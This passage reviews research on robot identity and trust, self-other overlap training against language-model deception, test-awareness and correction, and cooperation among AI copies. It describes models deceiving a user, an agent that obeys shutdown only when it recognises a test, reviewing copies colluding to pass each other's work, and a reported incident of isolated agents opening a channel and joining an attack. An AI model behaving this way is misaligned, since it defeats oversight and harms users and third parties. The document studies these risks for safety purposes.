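The experiment gave less support to the prediction about moving identities. Williams and colleagues reported in an early summary that the gap between trust in a body and trust in its identity depended on what had happened and which robot had done or reported it, not on whose voice gave the report.

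### What the replication confirmed

The robots' names may have influenced the ratings. In *Understanding and Influencing User Mental Models of Robot Identity*, Bejarano and Williams point out that "Honey" might suggest sweetness and "Bumble" carelessness, and that the voices also differed in gender. They repeated the experiment with 189 people in *A Gender-Controlled Replication Study on Deconstructed Trustee Theory* (2024). Some participants met Andrew and Tyler, who had masculine voices, and others met Sarah and Lauren, who had feminine ones. Ratings were equivalent for the two pairs, so the robots' gender probably didn't cause the original results.

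| Finding | Original study | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| The identity that caused the leak lost more trust than its body | Yes, for capability | Yes, for capability and reliability |
| The yellow body was trusted less overall than its usual identity | Yes, for reliability | No |
| The takeover made the yellow body seem a less suitable thing to trust | Yes, for capability | No |
| The takeover lowered trust in both the yellow body and its usual identity | No | Yes, for reliability |
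| The yellow body lost trust for reporting damage that the other robot had caused | Not among the main findings | Yes, for reliability |

The first result is the best supported. In the replication, its Bayes factor was about 100 on each scale, so the data were about 100 times more probable if causing the leak affected the gap between body and identity than if it didn't. The evidence for the takeover's effect was weaker, with a Bayes factor of about 11. The takeover also lowered trust in body and identity together, rather than widening the gap between them.

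Bejarano and Williams describe the last result as people's tendency to "shoot the messenger". The yellow body lost more trust than its usual identity, although neither had done anything wrong. Perhaps people blamed the damage on the name they heard and associated the bad news with the body they saw. If so, a company that used the nearest robot to report another robot's mistake would reduce trust in a robot that was working properly.

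Asking people to rate a body and its identity separately may have encouraged them to see the two as distinct. That could explain why the ratings differed, but not why the difference depended on who had caused the leak. Participants in both studies only watched a video, so the studies measured stated trust, not reliance.

### How many minds people infer

These differences can arise only if people first form an idea of how many individuals they are dealing with. Bejarano, Reig and colleagues showed 166 people animated drawings of three robots introducing themselves at a help desk. Each person saw seven of the 42 versions, described whom they could interact with, and rated how unified the group was on a scale from 0 to 100.

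| Cue | More separate version | Score | More unified version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking | Each robot speaks in turn | 69 | All speak at once | 84 |
| Reference to self | "I am" | 66 | "We are" | 87 |
| Naming | Human-like individual names | 52 | A group label such as "Help Desk" | 88 |
| Names and voices | All different | 54 | All the same | 80 |

Of the 1,112 descriptions, 586 suggested that the participant had inferred one mind behind several bodies, and 542 suggested a separate mind for each body. Some suggested both, often when one robot seemed to speak for the other two. One participant wrote that "Riley is the mind behind the three, interconnected units." Participants could judge only from the introductions, since the drawings showed no software and the robots did no work.

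Names and voices also affected the relationships people saw among the robots. When all three robots had different names and voices, 46% of the descriptions of these relationships treated the robots as unconnected individuals, and 2% treated several robots as the same entity. When the robots shared a name and voice, 8% treated them as unconnected individuals and 27% treated several as the same entity. When only one robot spoke and had a name, 21% of the descriptions put one robot in charge of the others. A designer who names only the robot at the front desk may therefore lead people to think it is in charge.

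The experiment can't establish how much each cue contributed, because it used 42 of several hundred possible combinations, and cues such as "we are" and a shared name often appeared together. It also didn't measure trust. In a study with 94 people, Bejarano and Williams (2023) examined how identity cues influence the way people distribute trust among the robots in a group. Their title, *No Name, No Voice, Less Trust*, suggests that people trusted silent, unnamed robots less.

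### Ping and Pong on one robot

If separate names can divide trust among bodies, they might also divide it within one. Moore, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Meet My Sidekick!*, tested this on Stretch 3, a wheeled robot with a camera for a head and a telescopic arm. They recruited 45 people on a university campus, excluded nine because of robot failures or survey errors, and analysed the other 36, 12 in each condition:

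- In the single-identity condition, a persona called Ping controlled the whole robot.
- In the shared-control condition, Ping and a second persona, Pong, both spoke through the head and said "we".
- In the split-control condition, Ping spoke from the head and appeared to control the head and wheels. Pong spoke from a $10 loudspeaker on the wrist and appeared to control the arm.

The two voices differed only in pitch, and the dialogue was nearly the same in every condition. The robot first encouraged participants while they entered data. It then made planned mistakes in two tasks, which participants did in either order. In one task, the robot sorted blocks alongside the participant, failed to pick one up and dropped another off the table. In the other, they built a row of blocks together until the robot swept the whole row onto the floor.

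With split control, nine of the 12 participants placed Ping in the head and Pong in the gripper. But seven of the 12 also did so with shared control, probably because Pong was the one that talked about picking things up. After each task, Moore and colleagues asked who was responsible for the mistakes.

| Task | Control | Blamed Pong | Blamed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Split | 8 of 12 | – |
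| Sorting | Shared | – | 8 of 12 |
| Arranging | Split | 7 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Arranging | Shared | 3 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

The pattern of blame differed significantly between the two conditions after sorting (p = 0.04) but not after arranging (p = 0.29). Sweeping the row away involved turning the wheels as well as moving the gripper, so people may reasonably have held both personas responsible.

Moore and colleagues had hoped that Ping would keep people's trust when Pong failed, but the planned analysis did not support this. Reliability ratings fell from 4.50 out of 7 after the encouragement task to 3.69 after sorting and 3.89 after arranging, with no evidence that the identity condition made a difference. Ratings of the single-identity robot showed no clear decline, although it made the same mistakes. With 12 people per condition, the study could easily have missed a real effect, but it found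 no sign that splitting a robot into separate identities protects trust better than giving it one.

A later exploratory analysis gave more favourable results. The researchers swapped four participants' ratings of Ping and Pong because those participants seemed to have confused the similar names. With the ratings swapped, Pong's reliability rating fell from 4.53 to 3.10 by the end of the study, while Ping's showed no clear change. However, three of the four were in the shared-control condition, where there was no correct way to divide the robot's parts between the names. The analysis also combined the two conditions, so the effect, if real, may come from having two personas rather than from giving each a part of the body.

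### Whether separate identities mislead people

Names make a fleet of robots easier to work with, because saying "Ida, bring the box" is quicker than describing which of three identical machines should move. *Design, Performance, and Perception of Robot Identity* (Jackson, Bejarano and colleagues, 2021) suggests that people may be most comfortable with one identity per body because they are used to it from other people. In Luria and colleagues' study, some users were uneasy when several identities occupied one body, though they reacted well to an identity that moved between bodies. A performance can also convey true information, as when robots that exchange data by network also speak to each other aloud so that people nearby can follow.

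But separate identities can hide facts that would change what a user says or does. Suppose a warehouse worker has been switching Max off early and tells Ida about it out of Max's hearing. If one system controls both robots, moving away from Max gave the worker no privacy. And if the same program produces both robots' answers, asking Max to confirm Ida's report wouldn't give the worker a second opinion.

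Separate identities could also protect the system's reputation at the user's expense. Jackson and colleagues imagine a central system that blames an unwelcome action on a "scapegoat" identity, so that people still think well of the rest. They intend this partly for cases where a robot has to refuse an immoral order, and say it needs testing. But a company could use the same method to hide a defect. In a project summary for NASA, *Performance of Autonomy and Identity for Trust and Workload-Sensitive Interaction*, Williams says that robots may perform different identities to control which bodies and identities people trust. This helps users only if it leads them to trust parts of the system that deserve it.

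People may trust Ida and Max less if they discover that the two are one system. Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment with 12 participants in which a robot playing a game appeared to reach for one object and then took another. The rules allowed this, but the participants trusted the robot less afterwards because they had learned that it could deceive.

The trust experiments can't settle this, because they measured only reliability and capability. *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust* (Ullman and Malle, 2019) explains that the questionnaire they used also covers how ethical and sincere a robot seems. Sincerity is the more relevant measure for someone who has just learned that when she talked privately with Ida, she was also talking with Max.

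Showing people the common mind would be more accurate, but Jackson and colleagues cite evidence that highly unified groups of robots seem more threatening than single robots or varied groups. By contrast, Bejarano, Reig and colleagues cite a study in which unity improved people's views of cooperative robots and made people more willing to interact with them. The evidence on failures is also mixed. In the Astrobee replication, people trusted the yellow robot less when another identity spoke through it, while a 2021 study by Samantha Reig and colleagues found that trust held up better after robot failures when an identity could move to another body.

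A designer could keep the robots' separate names and have Ida explain, on first meeting someone, that one system controls all the robots in the building and has access to anything said to any of them. People could then still call for Ida by name without being misled about privacy. Jackson and colleagues leave open whether separate identities would still work once people regarded them as a performance. An experiment using such an introduction could test this.

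### One robot drops a load

Suppose three identical warehouse robots have bodies A, B and C, and B's arm drops a crate. The cause is either a worn motor in B or a bug in their shared software. The second column below is a prediction that extends the experimental results to this hypothetical fleet.

| Arrangement | Whom the user will probably blame | If B's motor is at fault | If the shared software is at fault |
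|---|---|---|---|
| One identity per body | The robot in body B, under its own name | She is right | She trusts A and C too much |
| One identity that was in B and then moves to A | That identity, and to some extent body A if it reports the accident | She distrusts a healthy robot and may trust B again | She is right to distrust the robot in A, but may overlook B and C |
| One identity in all three bodies | The whole fleet | She trusts A and C too little | She is right |
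| Separate identities for the arm and wheels of each robot | The identity of B's arm | She is right | She trusts the arms on A and C too much |

If the arm and wheels had shared control, as in one of Moore and colleagues' conditions, she would probably blame both of B's identities.

When the motor is at fault, the moving identity is the most dangerous case, because the identity moves to body A while the worn motor stays in B. If people's distrust follows the name, as the Astrobee studies suggest, the user will be wary of A and may stand under B's arm because B now speaks with a different voice.

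"Blame" here means deciding which robot to trust less. Responsibility for the accident belongs to people, perhaps those who maintain the motors or those who released the software. A scapegoat identity could make those people harder to find.

Until somebody examines the robot, the user has to divide her suspicion between the two causes. Let a healthy robot drop one load in 1,000 and a faulty one drop one in ten. If 30% of such accidents come from shared software and 70% from a motor, body A's chance of dropping its next load is

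0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 0.1% = 3.07%

A user who blames only B will expect A to drop 0.1% of its loads, about one thirtieth of the true risk. A user who blames the whole fleet will expect 10%, more than three times the true risk. Users can't work out the true risk from the robots' names or voices.

If A lifts 20 test loads without dropping any, the probability of a software fault falls from 30% to about 5%, because a robot with that fault would do this only 12% of the time. A's chance of dropping the next load is then about 0.6%, while B's is still 10% regardless of the name it uses.

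The robots could also identify the faulty body when they report the accident. If they say only "Ben dropped a crate," the user can't tell which robot to avoid. She can if they say "The shoulder motor in body B failed, and the motors in A and C passed the same test," even if Ben's voice later comes from another body. Bejarano (2025), in *Understanding users' mental models of flexibly configurable multi-robot systems*, developed a display for tracking what each part of such a system can do. A display like this should keep the fault warning on body B when the identity moves.

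## Software agents and the line between self and others

A fault warning can stay with body B because the worn motor is there. A software agent has no body to label, and a company can run a thousand copies of it at once, so the line between the agent and others exists only in how its program handles information. Blurring that line spoiled the humanoid's model of its own body, but some researchers want to blur it in language models to make them more honest. Others want an agent to be unsure which of its copies is making a decision.

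### Making "you" and "Bob" look alike

In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) train a model to have more similar internal activity when it reasons about itself and about others in similar situations. They call this similarity self-other overlap. The idea comes from brain research on empathy. The brain's responses to a person's own distress and to other people's distress overlap more than usual in extreme altruists and less than usual in people with psychopathic traits.

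The training material is pairs of matched sentences. In one, "you" want to steal some item and might have to suggest a room to "yourself". In the other, "Bob" wants to steal it and the suggestion is for Bob. Each training step has four parts:

1. The program runs the model on the "you" sentence and records its activations, the numbers the model computes internally, at one chosen layer.
2. It does the same with the "Bob" sentence.
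3. It calculates how far apart the two sets of numbers are.
4. It adjusts the model slightly to bring them closer together.

The distance in the third part is the mean squared difference:

Loss = (1/n) Σ (sᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here sᵢ and oᵢ are the i-th activations for the "self" and "other" sentences. If a layer had only three activations, with values 0.8, −0.2 and 0.5 for "you" and 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 for "Bob", the loss would be (0.36 + 0.36 + 0)/3 = 0.24. Moving the "Bob" values halfway towards the "you" values would cut the loss to 0.06.

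The training sentences don't describe what is in the rooms, so training never shows the model an honest answer. The method relies on a model having no reason to mislead itself. If it processes Bob's question as it would its own, it should answer Bob as accurately as it would answer itself.

### A burglar, a treasure hunt and a game

The main test gives the model a scenario in which it and a burglar called Bob both want an expensive object. Only the model has been told which room the object is in, and Bob asks it which one. Sending him to another room, which holds a cheap object, counts as deception. Carauleanu and colleagues trained each of three models five times and tested every version on 250 examples, with objects and rooms that had not appeared in training.

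| Model | Deceptive answers before training | When asked to be honest | After training | General ability, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% | 7.26, 7.30 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 100% | 9.4% | 8.81, 8.40 |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 100% | 2.7% | 8.96, 8.50 |

The improvement carried over to seven rewordings of the scenario. In a treasure hunt, the two larger models stopped deceiving Bob altogether, but Mistral still deceived him in 99.7% of cases. Mistral's initial deception rate is uncertain. The workshop abstract of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* reports a fall from 95.2% to 15.9%.

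The evidence that the training reduced deception is stronger than the evidence that greater overlap caused the reduction. In Gemma, deception fell by 90 points, but the distance between "self" and "other" stayed at 0.527 in the part of the network where the researchers first measured it. They measured the attention layers, where the distance had fallen from 11 to 7.67, only after the first measure showed no change. Those layers were still a reasonable place to look, because the training acted on the output of one of them.

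The researchers also tried the method in a simple game. A blue agent can tell the real goal from a fake one, and a red agent can't, so red follows blue. They first rewarded blue for luring red to the fake goal, and blue learned to go there first and then double back. They kept this reward during the new training, which compared blue's activations when red was out of sight with its activations when the program edited red into view. Blue then behaved much more like an agent that had never had a reason to deceive.

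In this game, "self" unusually means that red is absent. Training therefore teaches blue to act near red as it would alone, which means heading straight for the goal. This helps red because red happens to be following. But if blue ignored red completely, it couldn't wait when red fell behind.

Overlap could help supervisors detect deception as well as reduce it. Average overlap distinguished the original deceptive agents from honest ones 94% of the time over 100 to 500 rounds of play, and every time over more rounds. However, these agents had not been trained for overlap, and a high score becomes weaker evidence of honesty once developers train for it.

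### Whether the agent can still help

Suppose a household robot sees its user's keys slide behind the sofa while she is out of the room. To be useful, it has to recognize that it knows where they are and she doesn't. If it assumes she knows everything it knows, it has no reason to tell her.

Carauleanu and colleagues acknowledge the concern and give several answers. They changed only one layer of each language model and used sentences specific to the task. In the game, they added a second term to the loss that penalises the agent for moving differently from its original version in the same situation. They expect larger experiments on language models to use something similar. They also tested the trained models on a story in which the model and Bob have seen the same object in different places. Mistral and Gemma still answered correctly every time when asked where Bob thinks the object is,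 while CalmeRys's accuracy fell from 100% to 95.2%.

This shows that the models can still report a difference in beliefs when asked directly, but not that they take it into account when nobody asks, as the robot must with the keys. In the burglar scenario and its seven rewordings, Bob also wants the same object as the model, so a model that had become honest and one that had confused Bob with itself would give the same answer. A scenario where Bob wants the cheap object would separate the two explanations, because an honest model would send him to the cheap room and a confused one would send him to the expensive room.

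Carauleanu and colleagues suggest that future training could use the "assistant" and "user" labels in a conversation as self and other. Results from *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) make this look risky. The study placed identical text in conversations as the model's own message, as the user's, and as a system message. In 13 of 25 models, internal activity differed for the model's own messages. No model without this difference could recognise its own messages. The study doesn't show what would happen if training erased the difference, but an agent that lost it might mistake a stranger's instructions for its own plan.

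Strengthening a model's sense of self can also improve its behaviour. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) is about how training on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. Self-recognition training was the only preventive intervention that improved GPT-4.1 on all four measures of misbehaviour, though its advantage over the alternatives was mild. The two methods target different faults, so their results are compatible, but they count against any simple rule that a weaker sense of self makes a model safer.

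Confusing one's own knowledge with another's becomes a practical problem when copies share memory. In *Mine or Yours?* (2026), two copies of one model read private cards about which of four delivery plans to choose. A link then lets one copy, the receiver, draw on its partner's memory as well as its own. Whenever part of the receiver's network looks something up, it gets a mixture:

Result = own + β × (partner's − own)

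β depends on the strength of the link and on how much attention each memory attracts. At β = 0.5 the receiver gets an even blend, which need not carry any label showing where each half came from. The researchers then ask it what its own priority was, what its partner's was, and whether anyone inserted another participant's memory into its own. They call it "misclaiming" when the receiver fails to keep the two apart. As a control, they can link a copy of the receiver's own memory instead, so that any confusion caused by the link itself shows up separately.

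### Not knowing which copy is deciding

Copies that share no memory can still be unsure which copy they are. Critch and Krueger (2020) call this self-indication uncertainty in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. A program may not know whether it is running in a safety test, in real use, or on a hacker's computer, or whether it is one of many copies facing the same choice. Critch and Krueger compare the program to a woman who wakes up unsure whether she is still dreaming.

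The name echoes the self-indication assumption, a rule from probability theory. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) describes the rule as requiring one to reason as if one had been picked at random from all the observers one might be. If a developer runs nine tests for every real deployment, and the agent can't tell them apart, the rule implies a 90% chance that the agent is in a test.

Critch and Krueger suggest that powerful systems may need such doubt to accept correction. The robot in the off-switch game deferred because it was unsure what its user wanted. An agent unsure whether it is being tested may be certain of its goal, but it has reason to obey a shutdown order if disobeying in a test would mean nobody ever deploys it. To illustrate, suppose deployment is worth 100 points to the agent, and a shutdown partway through would take away 40 of them.

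| Agent's rule | In the test | In real use | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always obey | It passes | It stops partway | 60 |
| Always refuse | It fails | The developer never deploys it | 0 |
| Obey only in tests | It passes | It carries on | 100 |

The last rule is the best for the agent and the worst for its users, but it works only if the agent can recognise a test. If the agent guesses correctly with probability a, and has to pass n separate tests, the rule earns it

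aⁿ × (60 + 40a)

With one test, this beats honest obedience once the agent's guesses are right more than about 69% of the time. With ten tests, they must be right about 95% of the time, if the clues in each test are independent. Developers can therefore strengthen the incentive to obey by testing often and making tests hard to distinguish from real use.

Critch and Krueger also warn that an agent built to wonder whether it is in a test may work out when it is being tested and behave well only then, which would make the tests worthless. A user can trust a passed test only to the extent that the agent couldn't recognise it as a test. Critch and Krueger don't settle whether an agent needs this kind of doubt to remain open to correction.

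The doubt might also make an agent more careful. An agent that might be running on a hacker's computer has a reason to take extra precautions before it shuts down part of an electricity grid, even if the order looks genuine.

### One vote or three hundred

Critch and Krueger illustrate doubt about the number of copies with a voter, Alex, who expects his party to win and considers staying home. He wonders whether many other supporters are thinking the same. Critch and Krueger describe the mental routine that makes the choice as unsure whether it is deciding for Alex alone or for everyone running the same routine.

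Suppose Alex's party has 1,000 supporters and its rival has 800 certain votes. Three hundred of the supporters, including Alex, reason exactly alike, and the other 700 will vote regardless. Winning is worth 10 points to Alex, and going to the polling station loses him 1 point. If only Alex stays at home, his party still wins by 999 to 800, but if all 300 stay at home, it loses by 700 to 800.

| | The routine decides for Alex alone | It decides for all 300 |
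|---|---|---|
| Vote | 9 | 9 |
| Stay at home | 10 | 0 |

If the probability that the routine is deciding for all 300 is p, staying at home is worth 10 × (1 − p) on average. Alex should vote if p is above 10%.

The comparison fits software better than people, since no two voters reason identically. Suppose that 500 copies of a purchasing agent find a supplier's website overloaded, and each chooses to retry in exactly one minute. Each copy adds almost nothing to the load, but together they overload the site again. A copy that evaluates the effect of all 500 making the same choice will pick a random delay instead. Agents can also make a collective mistake by obeying an instruction to shut down. As Critch and Krueger point out, shutting down all the agents in a system at once can be unsafe, just as a hospital can cope when one doctor takes a sick day but not when every doctor does.

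Real copies may have different instructions, different memories or slightly different code. Critch and Krueger think that whether two systems count as the same decision-maker may have to be a matter of degree.

### When copies cooperate against their users

The same reasoning can help copies at somebody else's expense. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, used a game that shows how. Each of two players receives 10 points per round and puts any number of them into a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally, so a player who contributes C out of a total of T earns

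(10 − C) + 1.6T/2

Each point contributed returns only 0.8 points to the player who gave it, so a selfish player facing an independent opponent does best to contribute nothing. If both players do this, they earn 10 each. But a player whose opponent is certain to make the same choice should contribute everything, because both then earn 16.

Nobody outside the game loses when both players earn 16. The result is different if one copy of an agent writes a program, another copy reviews it, and both want their work to pass. The reviewer could reason that if it is lenient, whichever copy reviews its work will be lenient too. Both would gain, and the user would lose the check she was relying on.

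Current models don't seem to reason this way reliably. Long and Teplica told four models in some games that they were playing "another AI agent" and in others that they were playing themselves, although the opponent was always a different model. When told to put collective welfare first, all four contributed 0.4 to 2.8 points less per round if they thought they were playing themselves. When told to maximise their own payoff, they contributed 2.0 to 3.3 points more, according to the paper's table of averages, though a sentence in its text states the opposite. These differences shrank to less than 0.7 points, and some changed direction, when the researchers reworded the instructions and stopped asking for reasons. A model that consistently reasoned as one of two identical copies would have contributed everything whenever it believed it was playing itself.

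Critch and Krueger discuss cooperation between machines under other research topics. They worry about systems that cooperate well with each other but leave people out, and suggest that coordination methods that a human can take part in may be considerably safer.

### A group can act as one without a shared self

Agents don't have to be copies of each other to act together. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses the term "emergent agency" for abilities or goals that appear at the level of a group. A dangerous ability can emerge when agents combine skills that are harmless separately. An emergent goal is an objective that describes what the group as a whole pursues, whatever its abilities. It depends on the members' objectives but doesn't have to match any of them.

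One common type of learning program has two parts, an actor and a critic. The actor chooses actions that the critic will rate highly, and the critic tries to predict the reward each action will bring. Neither part aims to maximise the reward, but the pair behaves as if it did. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) uses this example to support a test based on behaviour. Under this test, a group is a collective agent if treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed predicts what it does. Its members don't have to model one another or share a description of the group.

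Some groups of language models seem to depend on their members thinking about each other. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites work by Riedl in which agents prompted to consider what other agents might do organised themselves into goal-directed groups with stable roles that nobody had assigned. Each agent could still have had its own model of the others, rather than one they all shared.

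In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that these agents joined because they thought the group's work would be useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers".

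The agents could have coordinated on this scale through messages, similar goals and a willingness to help, so their coordination doesn't show that they had a shared self-model. Warehouse robots can likewise divide up boxes without any description of the team. To find a shared self-model, an investigator would have to identify a common record of what the group's members could do, change it, and see whether the agents changed their plans to match. Supervisors have no reason to wait for that result before cutting off an unauthorised channel, because agents can do the same damage without a shared self-model.
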